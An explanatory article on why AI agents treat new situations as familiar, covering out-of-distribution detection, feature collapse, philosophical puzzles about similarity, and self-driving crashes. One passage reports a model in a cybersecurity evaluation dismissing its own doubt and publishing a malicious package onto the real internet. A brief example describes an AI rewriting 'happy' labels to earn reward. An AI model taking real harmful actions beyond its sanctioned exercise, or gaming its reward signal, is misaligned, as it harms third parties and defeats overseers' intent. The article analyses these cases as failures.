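# Novel situations that an AI agent's representations make look familiar

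## What does it mean for a new situation to look familiar to an agent?

An AI agent, such as a self-driving car or a language model controlling a computer, takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do based on an internal description of them. Every such description leaves things out. Most omissions are harmless, since a car can drive without counting the leaves on each tree. But a new situation looks familiar when the description omits what makes it new. The agent then can't distinguish the situation from cases it has handled many times, so it acts as usual, with its usual confidence, and has no reason to stop or ask a person for advice. In machine learning, this problem is studied mainly in out-of-distribution detection, which tries to flag inputs unlike those a system has learned from. Deep-learning research in this field began only around 2016.

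The simplest example of the problem is an image classifier, whose only action is to name what is in a picture. Suppose a neural network trained only on photographs of cats and dogs is given a photograph of an airplane and outputs "dog" with 99% confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) uses a cat-dog classifier and an airplane to argue that such an error can occur as long as the airplane shares some of the features the network uses to tell cats from dogs, even if it doesn't resemble either animal in general.

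To arrive at the 99%, the network first turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features, typically hundreds or thousands of them. This list is the representation. A final layer turns the representation into one score for each category, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The largest share is the confidence. With two categories, only the gap between the scores matters: if the score for "dog" is 5 higher than the score for "cat", the share for "dog" is e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%. An airplane whose features happen to produce the same gap gets 99.3%, just as a spaniel would. The calculation has no option for "neither". Confidence measures how decisively one known category beats the others, and is at best indirect evidence that the input belongs to any of them.

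Let φ(x) be any agent's representation of an input x. Everything the agent computes afterwards, including its action, its confidence and any decision to ask for help, is some function g of φ(x). If a new input x′ has the same representation as a familiar input x, then g(φ(x′)) = g(φ(x)) for every g, so no later computation can tell the two inputs apart. Exact equality is rare in practice, but near equality is nearly as harmful, because small differences in the representation usually make small differences in the output. Researchers call this feature collapse. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes it as the false mapping of new inputs to representations that belong to features seen before, and adds that a network may have had no incentive to map them anywhere else.

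### Kinds of change, and how to score them

The cat and dog photographs come from a source with particular cameras, breeds and styles of framing. Statisticians call that source the training distribution. An input from the same source is in-distribution, and an input from any other is out-of-distribution, or OOD. The airplane and a drawing of a cat are both OOD, but in different ways.

In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the rule that links them to right answers stays the same; in symbols, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that learns from photographs and then faces cartoons, in which a cat is still a cat. Semantic shift is a change in what the input is. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses a strict version, in which none of the test categories appear in training, so every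 answer open to the model is wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so they can occur together. Its example is a vehicle whose perception system has learned to recognise cars by day. For that system, a bicycle is a semantic shift, a car at night is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both.

To catch such inputs, engineers compute a novelty score, a number meant to be high when an input is new. The simplest is low confidence. Other scores measure how far the input's representation is from those of the training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of the nearest category. This distance gives less weight to directions in which familiar inputs vary widely.

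Two figures measure how well a novelty score separates new inputs from familiar ones. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random new input above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of new inputs that fail to set off an alarm when its threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass, so lower is better. With an FPR@95 of 60%, the alarm would miss 60 out of 100 new situations. Neither figure accounts for how rare new situations are, which matters a good deal in practice. If one input in a thousand is new, the same alarm would go off for about 50 familiar inputs per thousand and have a 40% chance of catching the new one.

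### Known and unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) distinguishes errors that a model makes with low confidence, which serves as a warning, from errors that it makes with high confidence. It calls the first "known unknowns" and the second "unknown unknowns", terms taken from a remark by the American politician Donald Rumsfeld. Its example is a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that its clients' advertisements do not appear beside it. When a page's score is close to the boundary between "hateful" and "harmless", the model is likely to err, but the firm can see the low confidence and pass the page to a human reviewer. When the model labels a hateful page "harmless" with close to 100% confidence, no one sends the page to a reviewer, and the firm usually never learns of the mistake.

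Attenberg and colleagues call errors close to the decision boundary "near misses" and confident errors "big misses". They suspect that rarity often causes big misses, because a system's designers overlook what they seldom see. By their account, hate speech made up far less than 0.1% of web pages and included real examples that few people would think to list, such as hatred of dwarves or of data miners. The standard way to find errors is to have people check the cases where the model is least certain. This is of little use for finding big misses, and they write that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look". Later work has tried to direct the search better.

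A model can be confidently wrong about a whole class of things. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which all the dogs in the training pictures are black and all the cats are white or brown. The data record nose shape, whiskers, eye shape and coat colour. Colour alone separates the two animals perfectly in these pictures, so a model might well learn to use colour and ignore everything else. Such a model would label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

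The example is invented, but it shows two features of real cases. First, the error is systematic. The model fails on white dogs in general, which makes such errors easier to search for. Second, the training pictures showed the nose and whiskers, which the model could have used, but using them would not have changed its training score on any picture.

"New" and "unknown unknown" mean different things. Some new inputs produce low confidence, so a reviewer gets to see them. A model can also be confidently wrong about an input from the same source as its training data. The cases that matter here are in the overlap, where the input is new in a way that affects which action is right and the model is as confident as usual.

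### Strange looks and new consequences

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) counts an unseen variety of a known category, such as an unseen breed of animal, as a covariate shift, because the right answer is still among those the model can give. By that definition, the white dog is a covariate shift, like the cartoon cat and the car at night. Yet it leads to the same sort of confident error as the airplane, which is clearly a semantic shift. The division between covariate and semantic shift therefore describes what has changed in the world, but it doesn't settle whether the agent will now do the wrong thing. To judge that, we need to know whether the input looks strange to the agent, and whether the agent's usual response to inputs that look that way still works.

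Often an input looks strange but the usual response still works. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's answer did not change, nor should it have. Two well-known novelty scores nevertheless rated the zoomed picture as much more novel. Errors like this cause false alarms. An agent that stops for every such input wastes people's time, and its operators may learn to ignore it.

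A new situation is dangerous when the input looks ordinary, the agent responds as usual, and the response has consequences it never had before. "Ordinary" here means ordinary in the agent's representation. An agent may find an airplane unremarkable among cats and dogs, or take a white dog for a cat, though no person would. Hardly anyone could see some other changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts concept shift as a form of semantic shift. As statisticians normally use the term, concept shift means that the same input now requires a different answer. For example, if a city reverses the direction of a one-way street overnight, the street looks the same as it did the day before except at the corner with the sign, so a car that joins it halfway along has nothing unusual in view.

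How strange a situation looks is therefore a poor guide to whether its consequences are new. A detector that responds to strange appearances will flag the ostrich but miss the street. Yang and colleagues found this tendency in modern detectors, which respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

### Four places where an agent can lose the difference

Information about a situation passes through several stages before an agent makes a decision. Sensors record data, the network turns the data into a representation, a novelty score may summarise the representation, and some agents then reason explicitly. The difference between a new situation and a familiar one can be lost at any of these stages, and a fix for one stage does little or nothing at the others.

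Sometimes a new situation looks familiar because the agent's sensors don't capture what makes it different. A viola looks almost exactly like a violin unless the two lie side by side, because the telling difference is size, and a photograph of one instrument alone may give no scale. Yang and colleagues kept such pairs out of their test images because human labellers confuse them too. Better training cannot recover information that the input lacks. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding confident errors has this limit, since no algorithm can do better than blind search if the data contain no features that characterise the errors. Measuring additional features helps. *Exploratory machine learning with unknown unknowns* proposes a method that actively adds features when those recorded in a training set were too poor to reveal an unrecognised class hidden under the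 existing labels.

In other cases, the sensors record the difference but the representation discards it. Li and colleagues measured a real case similar to the invented example of the white dog. They trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it learned to tell apart with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, because nothing in the training task had required the network to distinguish cats from other furry animals. A novelty score based on Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The photographs already showed the dogs clearly, so the remedy has to change what information the network learns to keep rather than provide a sharper camera.

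A third possibility is that the representation keeps the difference but the novelty score misses it. A distance adds up deviations in hundreds of directions, so if a new input stands out in only a few of them, ordinary variation in the rest can hide the difference. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average when they restricted the distance to the directions that best exposed the new inputs. The representation already contained the information, but they needed examples of the new inputs to pick those directions, and directions that exposed one kind of novelty made the score worse at finding others. The fix is a better score, possibly without retraining, but it requires some idea of what to look for.

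Finally, an agent that reasons in words can notice that a situation is different and explain the difference away. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case involving the company's own model Claude Mythos 5. During a hacking exercise that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet it had reached was real. It then took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that everything was staged, and published the package. More sensors or a better novelty score would not have helped, because the model had already written down the doubt. A fix has to change how the agent weighs evidence against the task it wants to finish, or take the decision away from the agent.

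All four failures can look the same from the outside because the agent does something routine and gives no sign of trouble, so telling them apart takes a deliberate test. To distinguish a poor representation from a poor novelty score, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar inputs from new ones, using the network's features and the correct labels. Where even this classifier fails, they conclude that the features do not contain the difference and that no score computed from them can detect it. However, the test shows only that no linear boundary in the features separates the two groups, and a more flexible classifier might do better. Where the classifier succeeds and the novelty score fails, the problem is the score.

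Anthropic used a different check for the Claude case in a fuller assessment in September 2026. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to interpret those outputs as signs of a real system than the model had been during the exercise. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but its later reasoning did not reflect it.

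## Who or what decides that a situation is new?

Li and colleagues' image network was trained without images of dogs, yet its features placed dogs among the cats. A person who knows dogs would call the input new, but the network's features give no reason to do so. Each judgment depends on the categories and distinctions used to describe the world, which philosophers and AI researchers call an ontology. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats novelty as specific to an agent, so that an object can be new to one agent and familiar to another that knows more.

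Their definition makes this exact. With φ again standing for the agent's representation, let φ(Dᵢ) be that of the training examples in category i. A function μ scores how far φ(x) is from φ(Dᵢ). The input x is new if even the closest category is at least a threshold γ away:

min over i of μ(φ(x), φ(Dᵢ)) ≥ γ

One example is a robot that greets hotel guests by name. A guest is new to the robot until it has asked for his name and learned to recognise him. Another example is a learner that has encountered dogs and chickens labelled "animal" and then encounters a tiger. The tiger is a new instance, but whether it needs a new category depends on what the learner is for.

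This definition depends entirely on the agent's own representation. If the agent represents a dog with the same features as a cat, the dog is not new to the agent, and by this standard the agent has missed nothing. To say that it overlooked something, we need a standard outside the agent. Two arguments from philosophy suggest that the world doesn't supply one by making some things simply more alike than others.

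### Grue emeralds and the ugly duckling

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen date, say January 1, 2036, or if it is blue and no one observes it before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence seems to support the claim that all emeralds are grue as well as it supports the claim that all emeralds are green, although the two claims disagree about emeralds first observed from that date on.

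Suppose a miner digs up a green emerald on January 2, 2036. To an English speaker, it is one more green emerald. To someone whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", all earlier emeralds were grue and this one is bleen, so it is the first of its kind. A blue emerald would have surprised the English speaker but seemed ordinary to the other person. The two people have the same eyesight and the same records, and differ only in their categories.

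Goodman argued that whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is more contrived than "green". Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as "grue if observed before the date, otherwise bleen". His own reason for preferring "green" was its long record of successful predictions. The philosopher Richard Swinburne preferred it because a person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but has to know the date to tell whether it is grue.

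Swinburne's test gives people a good reason to prefer "green". It helps less with a neural network, because no one chose the network's features and they may have no simple description. The training labels don't identify a single category either. Pictures of cats and dogs fit the category "dog" and the category "dog or airplane" equally well, because no picture in the set shows an airplane.

In 1969, the physicist Satosi Watanabe attacked the idea of resemblance more directly, with a theorem named after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling". If birds are either white or dark and either large or small, these two yes/no features give four kinds of bird. A predicate is any rule that is either true or false of each kind. With two options for each of the four kinds, there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates, including one that is true of every bird and one that is true of none.

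A predicate that is true of both kinds in a pair can be true or false of each of the other two kinds, so every pair shares 2² = 4 predicates.

| Pair of kinds | Predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| Large white, small white | "white"; "white or large"; "white or small"; "any bird" |
| Large white, small dark | "large and white, or small and dark"; "white or small"; "dark or large"; "any bird" |

By this count, a large white bird has as much in common with a small dark one as with a small white one. Measuring more features doesn't change this, because with n kinds, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ predicates, which is always a quarter. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) later proved a general theorem that covers both the duckling and Goodman's emeralds.

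Few people accept the conclusion as stated. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) calls it absurd and looks for an assumption to give up, including assumptions about infinity. The weakest assumption seems to be that all predicates count equally. Two birds hardly seem alike just because each is "large and white, or small and dark". But anyone who rejects this assumption has to say which predicates count and by how much, which is the point of the theorem. The psychologist Douglas Medin and colleagues observed in 1993 that a barber's pole is more like a zebra than a horse is, if stripes are given enough weight.

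Every novelty score depends on a choice about how much each difference counts. Mahalanobis distance, for example, gives differences unequal weights. Even ordinary distance changes if an engineer records mass in grams instead of kilograms. In animals, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine suggested, natural selection may have determined which differences count by favouring those whose sense of likeness led to good predictions. In a trained network, the training task determines which differences count, and training removes many distinctions.

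### World, observation and agent

If novelty depends on a choice of features, the choice can at least be explicit and made outside the agent. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) set out a way to do this in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. They start with a world state w, which contains everything relevant to the task, whether or not the agent can detect it. A perceptual operator P turns the world state into an observation, x = P(w), and usually loses information. P covers the sensors and any processing of their data before the agent receives it. The agent's recognition function f takes the observation and the agent's current internal state and produces a new internal state and an action. N is the set of internal states that stand for "this is new", and it can be empty.

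Two further ingredients lie outside the agent. One is its experience E, the full record of world states it has been through, including those it never stored or has since lost. The other is a pair of dissimilarity measures, D_w for world states and D_o for observations. These depend on the task, so two states or observations that differ only in ways irrelevant to it can have a dissimilarity of zero. Whoever defines the task has to choose which features count. Boult and colleagues warn against too much confidence in this choice, because a new state may affect a task in ways that no one predicted.

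With thresholds δ_w and δ_o for how much difference to tolerate, a state w′ can be new at three levels:

- It is a world novelty if it differs enough from everything in the agent's experience: min over w in E of D_w(w, w′) > δ_w.
- It is an observation novelty if the same holds for what the sensors deliver: min over w in E of D_o(w, w′) > δ_o.
- It is an agent novelty if f sends the observation to a state in N, or can't match it to any internal state.

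An input that f matches to the wrong familiar state is therefore not an agent novelty. The framework can still record that something went wrong, because the three levels then give different results, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations of results.

| New in the world? | New in the observations? | New to the agent? | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous | A cat-dog classifier flags an airplane |
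| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | The classifier calls the airplane a dog |
| Yes | No | Yes | Imperceptible | An alarm goes off by luck on a street whose direction has changed out of view |
| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible ignored | A car drives down that street as usual |
| No | Yes | Yes | Faux | A transmission glitch in a familiar scene sets off an alarm |
| No | Yes | No | Faux ignored | The agent takes no notice of the glitch |
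| No | No | Yes | Faux | An alarm goes off in a familiar scene with no glitch |
| No | No | No | No novelty | An ordinary dog |

Imperceptible novelty corresponds to information lost at the sensors. Ignored novelty covers information lost at any later stage, whether in the representation, the novelty score or the agent's reasoning, and the framework doesn't distinguish between these stages.

Two more terms depend on a novelty's consequences. A managed novelty does little or no harm to the agent's performance, so an agent that meets only managed novelties can ignore them all and still do well. In a nuisance novelty, the harm judged from the full state of the world differs greatly from the harm judged from what the agent could observe. Boult and colleagues advise test designers to avoid nuisance novelties or allow for them in the scoring.

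In general, they write, only an oracle with access to the agent's full experience and the true dissimilarity measure could establish that a state is a world novelty. Real agents don't have that access, though investigators with good recordings can come fairly close to it after an accident.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by experimental Uber software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded and found no sign of a sensor failure. The road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later.

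The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software used this category to predict the object's movement. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane, then combined this goal with the object's tracking history, the list of its earlier positions, to predict a path. It assigned no goal to an object in the category "other". It treated such an object as stationary, and did not treat it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

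The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a person's observed speed to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed an object's category, it stopped using the tracking history and predicted a path as if the object had just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
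|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

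The woman was walking across the road from the car's left, but none of these predictions had her crossing it. Her successive positions would have shown the movement, but the software stopped using the earlier ones each time it put her in a new category. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it described her only as something ordinary that the car could safely drive past: a vehicle in the next lane, a bicycle in the next lane or an object standing still.

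The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to where she was crossing, and says that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In effect, whether the software classified someone as a pedestrian depended on their location. This is a strange way for a car to define the category, since it needs to brake for a person in the road whether or not there is a crosswalk.

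The case is hard to fit into a single row of Boult and colleagues' table. Whether it was a world novelty depends on what the cars had met on their earlier trips, and people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. It was arguably an agent novelty, because the software repeatedly classified the object as "other", a category for unknown objects. But the software predicted that any object in that category would stay where it was. An agent can thus label something as unknown and still treat it as routine. Liu and colleagues propose that a self-driving car that meets a new object should instead, by default, slow down as soon as possible. The rapid changes of category were also a sign that no category fitted well, but the software did not use it.

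The death had other causes besides the categories. When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to guard against false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe. The human operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

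In another accident, in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and came to a stop. According to the recall notice that Cruise filed with US regulators the next month, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet.

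In Tempe the software never kept a category long enough to predict where the woman was going. In San Francisco the taxi's software settled on one category, a minor side impact, and carried out the routine for it, which was to move out of traffic. That routine is reasonable after a minor side impact. The mistake was in the description that selected it, so a check of whether the taxi had followed the routine correctly would have found nothing wrong.

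### When an agent changes its categories

Uber's engineers could rewrite their software after the crash. A more capable agent might revise its ontology itself, which creates a different problem if its goals are defined in terms of the old categories. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental, it may no longer be obvious which states satisfy the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

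One option is to define the agent's goal over its sensor readings, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and an agent might learn to manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Suppose the agent's old ontology assigns a value U(r) to each old state r. For each new state s, a map m gives the probabilities m(r | s) that s corresponds to each old state. The value of the new state is then the average

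U′(s) = Σ m(r | s) U(r), summed over the old states r.

To find the map, de Blanc looks for translations in both directions that make the two models agree as closely as possible. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc scores each mismatch with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and minimises the total.

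He tried this on an agent whose model of a corridor has four locations and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, the second location to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle location has no counterpart, and the map divided it almost equally between the old second and third, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gives the right-hand end a value of 1 and everything else 0, as hoped.

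De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It is ad hoc, works only for models with a finite set of states and takes too much computation for large ones. The map also has to describe every new state as a mixture of old ones, because the probabilities for each new state must add up to 1. Like a softmax over "cat" and "dog", it has no option for "none of these". This does no harm in the corridor, where the extra location is just more corridor. But if the new location contained something that the old model had no state for, the agent would still give it a value borrowed from the old states.

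The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for a broader version of the problem, in which a concept that worked well in one model becomes ambiguous in a more detailed one. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, contains an example. An AI receives rewards based on pictures of people. Pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them, and the others have "sad". Later the AI becomes able to change the text, and it writes "happy" on pictures of unsmiling people.

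The counting used in the ugly duckling theorem also shows how much the training pictures left undecided. Two yes/no features, the expression and the text, allow four kinds of picture, but training contained only two of them. A rule that rewards the happy smiling pictures and not the sad unsmiling ones could reward or not reward each of the two missing kinds. Four rules fit the training data: reward smiles, reward the word "happy", reward pictures with both, or reward pictures with either. As long as expression and text agree, it makes no difference which rule the AI has learned. When they disagree, the four rules no longer all give the same answer, and the training rewards aren't enough to determine which rule the designers meant.

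Armstrong sees this as a good moment for an agent to become cautious or ask for human feedback. But the agent must first notice that expression and text disagree, which requires its model to represent them as separate features. Similarly, an agent has an ontological crisis only if it has already adopted a better description of the world. An agent that keeps its old categories after they stop fitting has neither a crisis nor a splintered concept. Uber's software, for example, did not change how it defined a pedestrian as the car approached the woman. Splintering can prompt an agent to ask about distinctions it has recently learned to make, but not about those it still cannot make.

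### Can an agent be wrong about what is new?

If novelty is relative to an ontology, a defender of the Uber software might say that it made no error. The software divided up the road differently from the investigators, and classed the woman as an unknown stationary object. Goodman and Watanabe seem to show that neither way of dividing up the road has a better claim to be true.

For this purpose, two situations differ when the right action differs. A car should drive past a stationary object beside the lane but brake for a person walking into the lane. An agent that represents both situations in the same way will do the same thing in both, so it must get one wrong unless some other action, such as slowing down, is good enough for both. This test doesn't require anyone to find the world's true categories, because people who classify things as grue and people who classify them as green can still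 agree that the car hit someone.

Boult and colleagues measure the cost of a wrong action as regret. If ℓ(w, a) is the loss from taking action a in world state w, and a* is the best action available there, then

regret(w, a) = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*).

The researchers tested the idea on CartPole, a standard computer task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation, but not gravity, the pole's length or the forces on the cart. Their agent chose each push by simulating the results of pushing left and pushing right. They then changed the physics of the task without updating the agent's simulation.

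The researchers were surprised that moderate changes in gravity, pole length or the strength of the push did not reduce the agent's performance. When the push was stronger or weaker than the agent assumed, its predictions were less accurate, but it still chose pushes that kept the pole up. A steady sideways force on the cart changed which way the agent should push, so performance fell, and it fell further as the force grew. Of these changes, the agent needed to learn only about the sideways force, because only that force made its old choices wrong.

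Regret still has to be separated from bad luck. Boult and colleagues imagine an invisible pendulum that sometimes swings into the pole. Even an agent that made the best possible use of its observations would sometimes let the pole fall. It would have regret if judged with full knowledge of the world, but not if judged by what it could observe. A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that the agent's representation was at fault, because the information available to the agent may not have supported a better action.

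After the Tempe crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software, which kept an object's tracking history when its category changed. Uber told NTSB that the new version would have correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was the company's own simulation, and because the new version included other changes, it doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history contributed. But if the result is right, the sensors had delivered enough information to avoid the collision, and the original software had lost it.

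The objection still has some merit when the goal is unclear. Regret depends on a loss, and someone has to decide what counts as a loss. Few people would dispute that a car hitting a pedestrian counts. In Armstrong's example it is unclear, because an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it is a success under one rule and a failure under another. If the AI made a mistake, it was to act on one rule without finding out which one its designers meant.

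## Why does training make different inputs look the same inside a network?

In Tempe, the software lost track of the woman's movement because engineers had written a rule that discarded her earlier positions. Nobody writes such rules for a trained network. Instead, training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, to reduce errors on the training examples. The network can lose any difference between inputs that doesn't help reduce those errors.

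Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, each spread evenly between −2 and 2 in the training data. It has to answer "yes" if a is positive and "no" if a is negative, and b has nothing to do with the answer. The network has a single internal feature, z = w₁a + w₂b, and computes everything else from z. Any weight on b then adds random noise to z. With the usual training loss, noise in the wrong direction costs more than noise in the right direction saves, so the loss is lowest when w₂ is zero. If we rescale the weight on a to 1, the trained network computes

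z = 1·a + 0·b.

The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 9) both give z = 1, even though (1, 9) is far outside the training data, where b never exceeded 2. Everything the network computes from z, including any decision to ask for help, is therefore the same for both. A score based on distance from the average z of the "yes" examples is misleading. That average is 1, so the score rates (1, 9) as perfectly typical and the ordinary input (2, 0) as more unusual.

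Extra layers don't restore lost information. Postels, Blum and colleagues point out in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (2020) that in a network without randomness, the entropy of the representation, a measure of how much information it can carry, can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next.

### Where the term comes from

The example simplifies one from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which coined the term "feature collapse". The paper's network assigns each category a centre among the features and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest centre. Training pulls each image towards the centre of its own category and pushes it away from the others. Training doesn't determine where an image unlike the training images should go, so the network may place it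 beside a centre. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, still uses the term.

So far, this explains only why collapse can happen. Most of the same group later showed that one kind of training rewards it. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied networks that feed their features into a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts the value at a new point from its similarity to known points, and it becomes less certain as the distance from them grows. In deep kernel learning, this similarity is between the features of two inputs rather than between the inputs themselves. For N training examples with target values y, training tries to maximise

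log p(y) = −½ log|σ²K + τ²I| − ½ yᵀ(σ²K + τ²I)⁻¹y + constant.

K is a table of the similarities between all pairs of training examples, σ² sets the overall scale, τ² is the amount of noise and I is the identity matrix. The first term is a penalty for complexity, and the second measures how well the model fits the targets. Once training has found the best scale, the second term equals −N/2, so any further gain must come from lowering the penalty. The penalty falls as the determinant of K approaches zero, which happens when two examples have nearly the same features. A network can lower the penalty this way because it can change the examples' features, whereas the data points in an ordinary Gaussian process are fixed.

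A calculation with only two examples shows which inputs it pays to merge. Let k be the similarity of their features, between 0 and 1, and suppose there is no noise. At the best scale, the quantity that training tries to reduce is, apart from a constant,

- ½ log((1 − k)/(1 + k)) if the two targets are equal, and
- ½ log((1 + k)/(1 − k)) if they are opposite, such as 1 and −1.

As k rises from 0.1 to 0.99, the first expression falls from −0.10 to −2.65 and the second rises from 0.10 to 2.65. The objective therefore rewards the network for merging examples that have the same target. This reward has no limit in principle, but the network's limited capacity restricts it in practice.

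This argument covers only training examples, but experiments provide evidence that new inputs get merged with them too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the plane almost into a line, and a point from a region with no training data landed on top of one of the clusters. The severity varied with photographs. One deep kernel model couldn't distinguish house numbers from its training images of animals and vehicles (AUROC 0.498), although it classified the animals and vehicles with 93.6% accuracy. Another reached an AUROC of 0.876 on the same test.

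Few networks use a Gaussian process, but ordinary classifiers can show the same effect. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues trained several classifiers on handwritten digits. Two older designs mapped pictures of clothing to the same regions of the representation as the digits, while a network built to preserve distances between inputs kept them apart.

### A theorem about what training discards

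*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025; a different team from that of *ImageNet-OOD*) offers a more general explanation. The paper considers networks trained on a single domain, meaning one kind of image, such as slides of colon tissue. It divides each input x into class features x_y, which determine the label y, and domain features x_d, which show the kind of image.

The theorem uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if A and B are independent.

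- A representation z is sufficient if I(x; y | z) = 0. Anyone who knows z learns nothing more about the label from the full input.
- A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation, so it contains nothing beyond what the label requires.
- The information bottleneck loss is L = I(x; z) − βI(z; y). It charges for each bit that z keeps about the input and gives credit for each bit about the label, with β as the exchange rate.

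The theorem states that if x_d and x_y are independent and all training images come from one domain, then any sufficient z that minimises L has

I(x_d; z) = 0.

All sufficient representations carry the same amount of information about the label, its entropy H(y), so they differ only in the penalty I(x; z). Because the two kinds of feature are independent, this penalty is at least H(y) + I(x_d; z). A representation that records only the label has a penalty of exactly H(y), so the representations with the lowest penalty keep no information about x_d. For example, with four equally common classes, the label takes 2 bits. If half the images are light, half are dark, and brightness is unrelated to class, a representation that also records brightness takes 3 bits and predicts the label no better.

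Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with Barney, a purple cartoon dinosaur. A model might classify Barney as a dinosaur and ignore the purple, because colour did not help it predict the class in training.

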